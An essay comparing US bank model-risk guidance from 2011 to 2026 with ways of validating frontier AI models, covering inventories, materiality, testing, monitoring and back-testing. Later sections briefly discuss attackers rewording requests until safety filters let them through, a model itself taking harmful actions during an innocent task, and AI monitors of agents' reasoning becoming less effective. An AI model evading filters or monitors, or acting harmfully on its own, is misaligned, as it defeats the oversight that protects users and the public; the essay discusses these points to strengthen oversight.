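# Independent Model Validation in Banks as a Template for Overseeing Frontier AI

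## Bank model validation and the guidance behind it

Model validation means checking that a quantitative model performs as expected for its intended use, and finding its limits. Banks in the United States do a lot of it because they use models to approve loans, value securities and calculate how much capital they need. From 2011 until softer guidance took over in April 2026, federal bank supervisors expected models to be checked by someone other than their builders, with the skill to find faults and the standing to get them fixed. Three agencies share this supervision: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and oversees many smaller state banks. Their examiners inspect banks and can require changes. Some proposals would apply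 parts of this arrangement to the AI that banks use and to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The value of these proposals depends on what the arrangement consists of and how well it served banks.

### A wrong model and a misused one

A bank that lends to households can use a statistical model to predict which applicants will stop paying. Its analysts fit the model to records of past loans, and the model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default within two years. For example, a bank might make 10,000 loans of $20,000 each and lose half the balance on every default. If the model estimates an average default probability of 2 percent, the bank should expect 200 defaults and a loss of $2 million, and it will set its interest rates and reserves to match. If the true rate is 4 percent, the bank will lose $4 million, even though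 nobody there did anything that looked imprudent at the time.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that carried the guidance to banks, names two main sources of such trouble. One is that the model is wrong. The longer text, which survives in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, says errors can occur at any point from design to implementation, including in the choice of sample, the numerical routines, the input data, and the shortcuts that make a complicated problem manageable. In the lending example, the analysts may have used data only on applicants the bank had approved, which left out the kind of borrower the model now scores. Or a programmer may have entered monthly income where the formula needs annual income.

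The other source is misuse. A sound model with accurate outputs can still do damage in a setting it wasn't designed for. A bank may put it in such a setting on purpose, for example by scoring small firms with a formula that its analysts fitted to households. It may also do so without noticing, if it keeps using the model in the same way while its customers or markets change. Reading the code line by line could catch the income error but not misuse, because the checker also has to know what the bank does with the model's output and whom it affects.

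The agencies defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be based partly or wholly on judgment, such as a loan officer's grade for a borrower's management, as long as the output was quantitative. Such a model has three components: one that brings in data and assumptions, one that does the calculation, and one that turns the result into a report a manager can use. The reporting component is easy to overlook, but a misleading report can lead to bad decisions even when the estimate is correct.

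The same text defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. This risk grows as models become more complex, as their inputs become less certain, and as more decisions of greater consequence depend on them. The FDIC text also asks banks to consider the risk of all their models together, since models that share data or assumptions can fail at once. The agencies' examples of harm were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, all of which fall on the bank. A faulty model also harms the applicants it wrongly turns away, but the list covers that harm only if it in turn hurts the bank. This matters when applying the guidance to AI, where much of the worry concerns people outside the company.

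Validation was the central part of the remedy. The Federal Reserve letter applied it to every component of a model, and to models a bank had bought as well as those it had built. Validators were generally to have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in the verdict. Their work was to continue after the model went into use. Validation rested on a principle the agencies called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. The agencies said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Because the definition includes the ability to get a model changed, a validator who finds the income error and documents it well has not provided effective challenge if nobody acts on the memo.

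### From the 2000 bulletin to the 2026 guidance

The OCC had written about credit scoring models as early as 1997. On 30 May 2000 it addressed models more broadly in *Model Validation* (2000), a nine-page bulletin to national banks. The OCC reported several instances in which decision makers had relied on erroneous estimates of price or exposure, or had read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their banks. In many more cases, it added, banks had escaped large losses only by luck. These examples already included both wrong models and misused ones. The OCC named no banks and gave no sums, so it is difficult to judge how common the problem was.

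The bulletin set out three ways to validate a model: an independent review of its logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of its predictions with what later happened. The OCC did not press strongly for any of them. It asked for independence from the model's builders "to the extent feasible" and left senior management to weigh the costs of validation against its benefits. But it warned that managing a bank's risks with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice", a phrase with a legal meaning.

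On 4 April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued the guidance that shaped the next fifteen years of bank model validation. Most bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's number, SR 11-7, and the OCC published the same text as Bulletin 2011-12. OCC (2011) announced that it replaced the 2000 bulletin. The main change was a wider scope, which still included validation but added expectations for how banks develop, implement and use models, and for how boards, senior managers and internal auditors oversee this work. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year.

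In June 2017 the FDIC adopted the guidance with technical changes, extending it to state banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The FDIC did not expect it to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

On 6 October 2025 the OCC eased its expectations for community banks, which it defines as banks with up to $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2025) says that these banks need not validate their models every year, and that examiners will not mark a bank down solely for how often or how widely it validates, provided the bank has reasonably fitted that choice to its risks. The OCC explained that the 2011 guidance had called it good practice to put all models through full validation "at some fixed interval", and that banks had come to read this as a requirement to do so every year. Even small banks with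 simple models were running full validations annually or setting up in-house modeling teams in case a supplier's model failed them.

The OCC described that bulletin as a first step in a broader review, which ended on 17 April 2026, when all three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the examiners' handbook on the subject, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the 1997 credit scoring bulletin. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is addressed mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI. Its definition of model risk is narrower, limited to adverse *financial* consequences. The agencies kept effective challenge but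 now tie the quality of validation to the rigor of the review rather than to a bank's organizational structure. They also mostly describe what "sound practice" involves, whereas in 2011 they repeatedly wrote that banks "should" do something.

### What guidance is in law

A federal agency that wants to bind companies normally issues a regulation, after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. An agency can issue guidance without that procedure, to explain how it sees a problem and what its staff will look for. Departing from guidance does not in itself break the law. All of the 2011 guidance was nonbinding in this way.

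The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered the legal status of SR 11-7 in a 2019 legal opinion, *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*. Senator Thom Tillis had asked whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve answered that its supervisory letters do not bind any institution. GAO accepted that but still concluded that the letter was a rule, which the Federal Reserve had never submitted. The statute exempts procedural documents that do not substantially affect outsiders, but GAO held that this exemption did not apply because the letter listed actions that could lead banks to change how they run lending, capital planning and other core business. GAO relied on the letter's wording and earlier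 cases, and did not examine how banks had behaved.

The law firm Davis Polk wrote in 2026 that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it carried the force of law. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors had stretched the guidance beyond its original purpose. Neither source is neutral, since the firm advises banks and Bowman was speaking two weeks after the agencies had loosened the guidance. But the OCC's account of small banks paying for annual validations that nobody had strictly required supports their claims and is a concrete sign of pressure on banks.

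Although the guidance had no legal force, examiners could pressure banks to follow it by criticizing those that fell short. Banks take such criticism seriously because federal law lets supervisors act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, and the OCC had been telling banks since 2000 that relying on unvalidated models might be one.

The 2026 guidance removes the first of these levers. In it, the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote keeps the second, so supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

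Four months later, on 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC also narrowed what counts as an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Their regulation gives the phrase its first binding definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join but has adopted comparable standards through guidance. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) summarizes the test, which has been in force since 2 November. A practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already done material financial harm or, if it continues, be likely to materially harm the bank's financial condition or put the federal deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. When it announced the rule, the OCC (2026) said that examiners are to prioritize material financial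 risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation.

A missing validation is, by itself, a matter of process. Under the new test, an examiner at a bank with $50 billion in assets would probably not be concerned about the lending model above, with its unexpected $2 million, but might be concerned about the same error in a model that sets the reserves for the bank's whole loan book. There are therefore two bank templates to choose from, the one in use from 2011 to 2025 and the 2026 text. Whatever model validation achieved under the first, it achieved while examiners were pressing for it, and a copy of the 2026 text would lack most of that pressure.

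### Proposals to reuse the approach for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Some also publish risk reports explaining what they found about their models and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The framework resembles a bank's policy on model risk, and the report resembles the file that a validator receives from a model's builders. But a validator can check the lending model against the one job it has, while a general-purpose model has thousands of jobs, many of which its developer never planned.

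The fullest proposal for these companies came before any of them had published a safety framework. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, suggested that AI developers adopt a division of roles that is standard in banking. The units that build products own the risks, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal audit checks both. The proposal shares with model validation the idea that people other than the builders should do the checking, though Schuett was not writing about model validation as such. Unlike the bank supervisors, he was concerned mainly with harm to individuals and society, and only secondarily with losses to the company.

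Schuett expected three benefits. Clear roles would expose risks that nobody covers, for example because two teams each assume the other is handling them. Auditors would find safety practices that look good on paper but do not work. The board would have a source of information other than the executives it oversees. However, he found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk in any industry, and he described his own case as theoretical. He added that even good evidence from banks might not carry over, since AI companies are built around research and the risks of a general-purpose technology are broader. The proposal is a reasonable bet on organizational design, but it draws on banking's practice without a record of results to support it.

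Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (American Banker, *Patrick T. Harker*), makes a narrower claim about the AI that banks themselves use. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued in September that recent federal guidance had stopped short of setting rules, but that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. His case is easier than Schuett's because examiners already have legal powers over a bank that adopts an AI system, whereas Schuett's plan rearranges roles inside a company and creates no outside authority.

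The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research center at the London School of Economics, warned against forcing AI into current frameworks for model risk. It based its argument on past errors of classification. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, bankers and regulators sorted deposits into types such as core and non-core, or retail and wholesale, and assumed these types were a good enough guide to which deposits might be withdrawn. The depositors who ran were the uninsured ones, a category that few had been watching. A bank could be falsely reassured in the same way if it classifies an AI agent as a model and gives it the checks that suit a lending formula.

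The OCC has still chosen to extend the old practices. In the autumn of 2026 it gave examiners a framework for banks' generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" after a term in an executive order of that October. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to use the framework as a supplement to existing model risk management and not to treat such AI as a separate category of risk. But it suggests that banks sort these systems by the possible consequences of failure, with more independent validation for those whose failure could do more harm. A simple rule-following program that can initiate payments may so rank above a far more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

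## Which models are checked, for what use, and when

Before validating a model, a bank has to recognize it as one, put it on a list and judge how much depends on it. A tool missed at one of these steps may never reach a validator. Each step also depends on someone being able to say what the model is for, which is easy for a credit-scoring model and very hard for a general-purpose AI model. This difficulty is the main obstacle to copying the bank regime for frontier AI.

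### The steps before a bank uses a model

The 2011 definition of a model, in the FDIC text, covered only methods with a quantitative output. A language model would have qualified when it read a loan application and returned a default probability, but not when it drafted a letter to the applicant. The agencies added in a footnote that banks should also put such qualitative methods through a rigorous control process. In 2026 the agencies also excluded software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as a program that freezes an account after three failed log-ins.

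British supervisors set a broader scope. *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), published in 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, allows a model's output to be qualitative. The authority also asks firms to consider applying parts of the regime to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. This closes a loophole, since a business unit in a hurry could otherwise avoid validation by calling its new tool a calculator.

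Once a bank has recognized a model, it adds the model to an inventory. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants each entry to include the model's purpose, its limitations, the findings from validation and the people responsible. Firms should also compare the intended use with the actual use, and record the range of data the developers used to fit the model. If the analysts fitted the lending model to households earning between $30,000 and $200,000, an entry showing that branches now use it for applicants earning $20,000 would expose a misuse that a reviewer could not find from the code alone. A firm-wide inventory also shows which models feed others. If the lending model's default estimates go into the model that sets reserves, a mistake in the income field will distort both.

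Validation is expensive, so banks rank their models by materiality. In the 2026 guidance, the FDIC and the other agencies define materiality as a combination of exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the business depends on the model's output, which a bank can measure by the size of a portfolio. Purpose is a judgment about the kind of decision the model supports, and models for meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk generally rank higher. If the lending model covers 10,000 loans of $20,000 each, its exposure is $200 million. A bank could reasonably call a model immaterial if it only picks which of those borrowers receive a brochure. The agencies accept that a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

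A model that the bank wrongly ranks as immaterial gets very little of the scrutiny that might reveal the mistake. Under the British rules, someone independent reassesses each model's tier as part of validation, and firms periodically review the ranking method itself, but the American text includes neither check.

In 2011 the agencies wanted the depth of validation before first use to match the risk. A bank that found significant deficiencies was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If a bank could not do the necessary checks in time, for example because a new product had too little data, it could still use the model if it told users and senior managers what it had not checked and added other controls. For the lending model, one such control might be a limit of 500 loans, which would hold the exposure to $10 million until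 enough borrowers had built up a repayment record.

### What the agencies loosened in 2026

The 2011 guidance asked for a yearly review to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. The reviewer could simply affirm the earlier work. Material changes to a model also called for validation, whenever they occurred.

The 2026 guidance sets no interval for validation. The timing now depends on the model's purpose and method, on how often and how much it changes, and on "other practical constraints". The argument for this is that validators are scarce and should spend their time on the models that matter most. But a fixed schedule triggers a review even if no one has noticed a problem. For example, a bank's borrowers may change a little every quarter without any single change being large enough to prompt a new review of the lending model.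 Neither the guidance nor the OCC bulletin announcing it includes figures on how many faults the annual reviews had caught, so it is hard to say how much protection the change removed.

The 2011 text allowed temporary use of a model when a lack of data or other limitations made the checks infeasible. The FDIC and its partners now accept other reasons for using a model before validation is complete, for example "an urgent business need". The bank should still consider the model's limitations, inform the people affected and set controls. But while a validator can confirm a shortage of data, the people who call a business need urgent are often the ones who want the model.

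The $30 billion asset threshold is a presumption, and the agencies say the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or with activities outside traditional community banking. Size is a fair proxy for risk in banking because a bank's balance sheet roughly limits how much it can lose through its models. It would be a poor proxy in AI because a small company can release a model that is dangerous to people who have never dealt with it, and the company's assets don't limit that harm.

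Neither Britain nor Canada uses such an asset threshold. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 covers firms approved to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It took effect in May 2024, and firms assess themselves against it at least once a year. Canada's Guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions finalized in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods. Both countries have kept AI within model risk management rather than excluding part of it, but there is little evidence yet on whether their banks can validate it well.

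### A model with no single use

The Prudential Regulation Authority describes the validator's main job as giving an unbiased opinion on whether a model is sound for a particular use case. The lending model's use case might be scoring applications for household loans of up to $50,000. Knowing this, a validator can work out which data to test on, how large an error the bank can tolerate and which applicants the model should not score.

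A general-purpose language model has no such starting point. Its developers train it on a vast range of text, so no income bracket or other simple boundary marks where it becomes unreliable. A developer could state its purpose as "assist users with a wide variety of tasks", but a validator could not derive a pass mark from that.

Misuse also means something different for frontier AI than it does in banking. A banker who misuses a model usually wants it to work and is mistaken about whether it will. The worst misuses of a frontier model include cases where it works as the user hoped, such as when it gives someone competent help in making a pathogen. Checking fitness for purpose would not catch these cases, because the model does what the user wants.

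### How bank authorities handle generative AI

The April 2026 guidance from the FDIC and the other two agencies leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. In a footnote, the agencies explain that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion is odd as a judgment about risk, since language models would rank high on the factors that the agencies had linked to model risk in 2011, such as complexity. A better reason for it is that the validation the agencies describe suits such models badly. A bank that carried out that validation anyway might be falsely reassured, as the Systemic Risk Centre had warned.

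Banks are still responsible for what the guidance excludes, since the same footnote tells them to use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for it. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have an obligation to address these risks. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the silence leaves bankers to sort out many concerns by themselves, especially about agentic AI.

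By June examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations anyway, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six unnamed people as saying that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. The federal agencies had also promised in April to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They had not issued it by mid-May, according to Orrick (2026), and it is not clear that they have since.

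The most detailed federal response is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners released on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC suggests that a bank's ranking reflect the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and how closely people oversee it. The April definition of materiality includes neither autonomy nor human oversight. The April definition also leaves out simple software, such as a rule-following payment program, that could rank high under the November framework.

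Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how the ranking would work. Before deployment, a bank may write down what a system is and is not for, who may invoke it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may then assess that use, considering factors such as whether the bank can reverse a mistake, and reassess it after a material change. The OCC also distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can intervene.

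Suppose a bank's AI agent makes 5,000 payments a day. If a clerk needs one minute to approve each payment, approvals take more than 80 hours a day, or the work of over ten full-time clerks. The bank will be tempted to move its clerks from approving each payment ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). Under the OCC's scheme, that change should raise the agent's risk ranking even though the software is the same.

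The OCC has in effect restored the statement of purpose by letting an examiner review a language model in one job, with one set of permissions, rather than the model as a whole. This is sensible for banks because they choose the jobs and can withhold the permissions. But the framework mostly lists things a bank "may" do, and it sets no enforceable standards. The bank also has to judge a system that another company built and may change.

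### What a frontier developer could validate

A developer could follow the OCC and validate each use of its model. This would suit a product with a narrow job, such as an agent that only fixes bugs in a customer's code, but it is impractical for the underlying model. A developer that identified 50 main uses and updated its model monthly would need 600 assessments a year. These would still cover only the uses it had thought of, and would leave out misuse that nobody registers, such as planning a biological attack. Hospitals, banks and other companies that use the model should do most of the use-by-use validation, because they know the job and see the results.

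Developers mostly test for the few dangerous capabilities named in their safety frameworks. These tests check whether a model could enable a particular harm in anyone's hands, rather than whether it is good enough for a stated purpose. The list is short enough to work through before release, and the tests do not depend on users being honest about their plans. But dangers missing from the list go untested, and failing to find a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it if the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. The tests also do not show whether the model is reliable in ordinary uses, such as giving mortgage advice.

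These tests are more like the bank's ranking step than like validation. A developer that finds no dangerous ability can release the model with ordinary precautions, much as a bank only monitors a model it has ranked as immaterial. If the tests do find one, the developer knows that the model needs much more work, but not whether it is safe to release. If that comparison is right, the most useful rule to borrow is the British one under which someone independent reassesses each model's tier. Wrongly ranking a model as low-risk would do far more harm here than at a bank, since it would excuse the developer from most of the later precautions.

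A third option is to validate the safeguards, which are meant to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring suspicious accounts. Unlike the model, safeguards have a definite purpose. A filter that gives each request a probability of being dangerous would even meet the 2011 definition of a model. A validator can measure how many dangerous requests it lets through and how many harmless ones it blocks.

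A filter's error rate needs more careful interpretation than a lending model's, because an attacker can reword and resubmit a request many times, which borrowers do not usually do. If a filter catches 99 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. In practice, attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the odds of success, while a developer that closes accounts after a few suspicious requests lowers them. Validators should therefore test the whole set of safeguards against a persistent opponent.

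Validating safeguards is the closest match to what bank validators already do, and safeguards are the right thing to validate once a model has a dangerous ability. But the result applies only to the setup tested. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it without the filters. The result also doesn't apply if the developer's own staff use a version with fewer restrictions. And a filter designed to stop malicious users may not stop a model that itself takes harmful actions while carrying out an innocent task.

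### What counts as first use

For banks, it is fairly clear when model use begins. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines model use as relying on a model's output as a basis for business decisions. A lending model is therefore in use once the bank relies on it to price new loans, but not while it is still running on old data in a test system.

A frontier developer starts using a new model well before release. Its engineers may spend weeks or months using it to write code, run experiments and analyze results, some of which go into the next model. This already counts as use under the British definition, so a developer that treats public release as first use checks the model too late. Internal use also carries its own risks, because the model may have access to source code and computing clusters that customers cannot reach. The inventory would need to show internal use. The 2011 guidance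 asked banks to list a variation of a model separately if it needed its own validation, and by that rule the internal version with fewer restrictions would have its own entry.

Published safety frameworks partly specify which models are checked and when. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered frontier models the company planned to release and agentic systems that substantially advanced the capability frontier, including significant ones deployed only internally. A change in how OpenAI offered an existing model, such as releasing its weights, could also trigger a new assessment. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better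 methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

These triggers are a developer's version of the bank rule on material changes, and their effect depends on the baseline. Suppose each update raises effective compute by a factor of 1.4. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, no update comes near a fourfold increase. Anthropic's rule required comparison with the last fully assessed version, so the fourth update would reach 3.8 times that version's effective compute and the fifth would reach 5.4 times, triggering an assessment. The six-month provision worked somewhat like the banks' yearly review, because it could catch improvements that didn't come from more computing power. But the developer makes these measurements itself, and a model can gain an ability that was not expected from its training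 compute.

Customers have a related problem, because a supplier may change the model behind an agent after a bank has approved it. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to models that suppliers update continuously. That helps only if the bank knows about the update. A bank could ask for notice in its contract, or keep using a fixed version until it has tested the new one.

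The 2026 exception for urgent business needs should not be carried over to AI developers. They compete to release models within weeks of one another, so almost every release could qualify. The older approach to temporary use would work better. Until the assessment is finished, a developer could limit a new model to a small group of staff, log everything it does and keep it away from the systems that train its successors.

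## What validators test, and what they cannot

The 2011 guidance divided validation into three parts: judging whether a model's design made sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. The agencies wrote all three for models that produce numbers. Some of the work carries over to frontier AI, but comparing outputs with later events, which gives banks their strongest evidence, carries over least well.

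### Conceptual soundness

A review of conceptual soundness starts with the developers' file, which covers the theory behind the model, the data, the choice of variables, the mathematics and the test results. In the FDIC text, validators were to judge the quality of this evidence, run further tests where necessary, and compare the design with alternative theories. They also had to check that the data resembled the bank's customers or markets.

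For the lending model, a validator might first check the direction of each effect. Other things being equal, a higher income should lower the chance of default. If it raises the chance in the fitted formula, the data or the code probably contains an error. The validator next does a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how much the output changes. Raising an applicant's income from $60,000 to $61,000 might reasonably lower the estimated default probability from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. If the estimate drops to 0.5 percent, the model is unstable around that point. The validator then changes several inputs together to look for unexpected interactions, and tries extreme values to find where the model fails.

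Testing establishes the limits within which the bank can trust the model. If the tests reveal a weakness, management can modify the model, rely on it less, restrict its use or have a new one built.

A large language model has no accepted theory that could play the same role. Its developers know exactly how they built and trained it, but they cannot derive from this what it will do when a customer asks for medical advice. A validator cannot check whether any one of its billions of weights has the right sign. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. It adds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on the prompt and connected tools.

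Validators inside banks have run into the same problem. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, write from experience at Wells Fargo, a large US bank. They call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of the data behind a large language model, because there is so much of it. They see some hope of explaining single answers, for example by tracing each fact to a source document. Explaining the model's overall behavior is much harder, and they suspect it will require a new idea of what counts as an explanation.

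Sensitivity analysis is still possible but much less precise. A change in income can be measured in dollars, but text has no comparable unit. Adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse its meaning, while rewording the whole prompt may leave its meaning intact. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work on risk models at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, acknowledge in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) that there is no universal way to measure the distance between two prompts.

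Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but were giving their personal views, are more optimistic about the soundness review. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they think it carries over to AI agents as a review of architecture and containment, meaning the permissions, spending caps and shutdown controls around the agent. This is workable because an engineer doesn't need a theory of language models to confirm that an agent has no access to the payment system. However, such a review shows how much damage the agent could do, not how likely that damage is.

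### Ongoing monitoring

Monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Validators use live data, records of what users do with the outputs, and information about changes in the bank's products, customers or markets. They check that the data feeds are accurate and complete, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that managers' reports are correct. If a software update began sending the lending model monthly income instead of annual income, these checks should catch it.

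They also study overrides, when a user ignores or reverses the model's output. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applicants whom the lending model would have refused, with an average estimated default probability of 10 percent. If only nine of them default, rather than the 30 implied by the model, the officers know something that the model leaves out, perhaps that seasonal workers' incomes recover every spring. The agencies regarded a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model needed revision. But overrides are biased evidence because users are less likely to challenge an output that benefits them, according to the FDIC text. Officers whose pay depends on loan volume will dispute refusals more often than approvals.

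Benchmarking compares a model's estimates with those from another source. A bank can check a lending model against a credit bureau's score, or a fast pricing model against a more accurate one that takes too long to run every day. If the lending model predicts that 2 percent of a group of applicants will default and the bureau's score implies 3.5 percent, the validator knows to investigate the estimates for that group, but not yet which is wrong. Agreement is only modest evidence in the model's favor, since both sources may share a flaw.

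AI researchers use "benchmark" in a different sense, to mean a fixed set of tasks on which they score and compare models. A good score shows that a model can do those tasks, but it reveals little about the model's current work for customers, which is what a bank's monitoring is meant to check.

Frontier developers can log an agent's actions, and they have a close equivalent of overrides when an engineer rejects an agent's code or a user rewrites its answer. Tracking these rejections by type of task would be an easy way to find weak spots. But people can only override actions they review, so this evidence will become scarcer as agents do longer tasks with less supervision.

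Developers partly make up for this by having one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Nagaraj and Lee also expect monitoring to carry over only partly from banking to AI. The model underneath an agent changes from version to version and attackers adapt, so an agent's record from one quarter is a weaker guide to the next than a lending formula's would be.

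### Outcomes analysis

For outcomes analysis, validators need a model's forecasts and a record of what then happened. They set an expected range, check how often outcomes fall outside it, and investigate whether the cause is a missing factor, some other error or chance. If outcomes keep falling outside the range, the bank recalibrates or rebuilds the model. When it adjusts a model, it tests the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and should switch to the new version only if it does better.

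Validators need several tests because each misses some errors. If the lending model gave every applicant exactly half the true default probability, it would still rank the applicants perfectly. It would pass any test of ranking while the bank lost $4 million instead of the predicted $2 million. A test of accuracy would catch the error. The model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 loans. If it were right and borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the count outside a range of about 172 to 228. Real ranges are wider because a recession hurts many borrowers at once, but validators would still have to explain 400 defaults.

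This test takes two years, the length of the forecast, so the agencies wanted banks to supplement it with early-warning measures. For example, a bank might count the borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months.

Back-testing, the best-known form of outcomes analysis, compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes over a period not used to build the model, matching the timing of the outcomes to that of the forecasts. Developers often also test a model on data set aside from their original sample, but the agencies did not accept this as a substitute for back-testing. If the original sample comes from a boom, the loans set aside do too, so they can't show how the model would perform in a downturn.

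The standard example is value-at-risk. If a trading desk's 99 percent one-day value-at-risk is $10 million, the model implies that the desk will lose more than that on one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, losses should exceed the figure about 2.5 times. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, sorts models into three zones by how many times losses actually exceeded the figure. The table shows how often a model would land in each zone in two cases, one where the model is sound and one where losses really exceed its figure on 2 percent of days, assuming that each day is independent of the others.

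| Exceedances in 250 days | Basel zone | Sound model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | less than 0.1% | 3.0% |

A sound model has about an 11 percent chance of five or more exceedances in a year. A model whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as they should has a 44 percent chance of four or fewer, which would look acceptable. More data reduces both errors. Over 1,000 days, with failure set at 15 or more exceedances, the sound model would fail about 8 percent of the time and the faulty one would pass about 10 percent of the time. But collecting that data takes four years, during which the markets and the model are likely to change.

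It also matters whether exceedances are independent of one another. The FDIC text tells banks to look for clusters of exceedances as well as count them, because five in one week suggest a different fault from five spread over the year.

Despite these weaknesses, the test is useful because a rule can use its result directly. Under the Basel Committee's original 1996 scheme, a bank multiplied its value-at-risk by at least three to find the capital it needed, and a result in the red zone raised the multiplier to four. Frontier AI has no comparable test with an agreed count and a penalty attached.

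### Failures that are rare or have never happened

A trading desk learns its profit or loss every day, but for much of what a general-purpose model does, such as giving advice or drafting a plan, no later event settles whether the output was right. Forecasts of the worst outcomes are even harder to check. For example, nobody can back-test a forecast of how often AI models will help start an epidemic, because there is no record of such epidemics.

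Nagaraj and Lee try to fill the gap by adapting the formula behind the lending model's expected loss of $2 million. That formula multiplies the probability of default by the share of the money lost in a default and by the amount at stake. For an AI agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how far the harm reaches. The structure is helpful, but they describe their numbers as illustrative and leave open how to estimate these quantities from real use.

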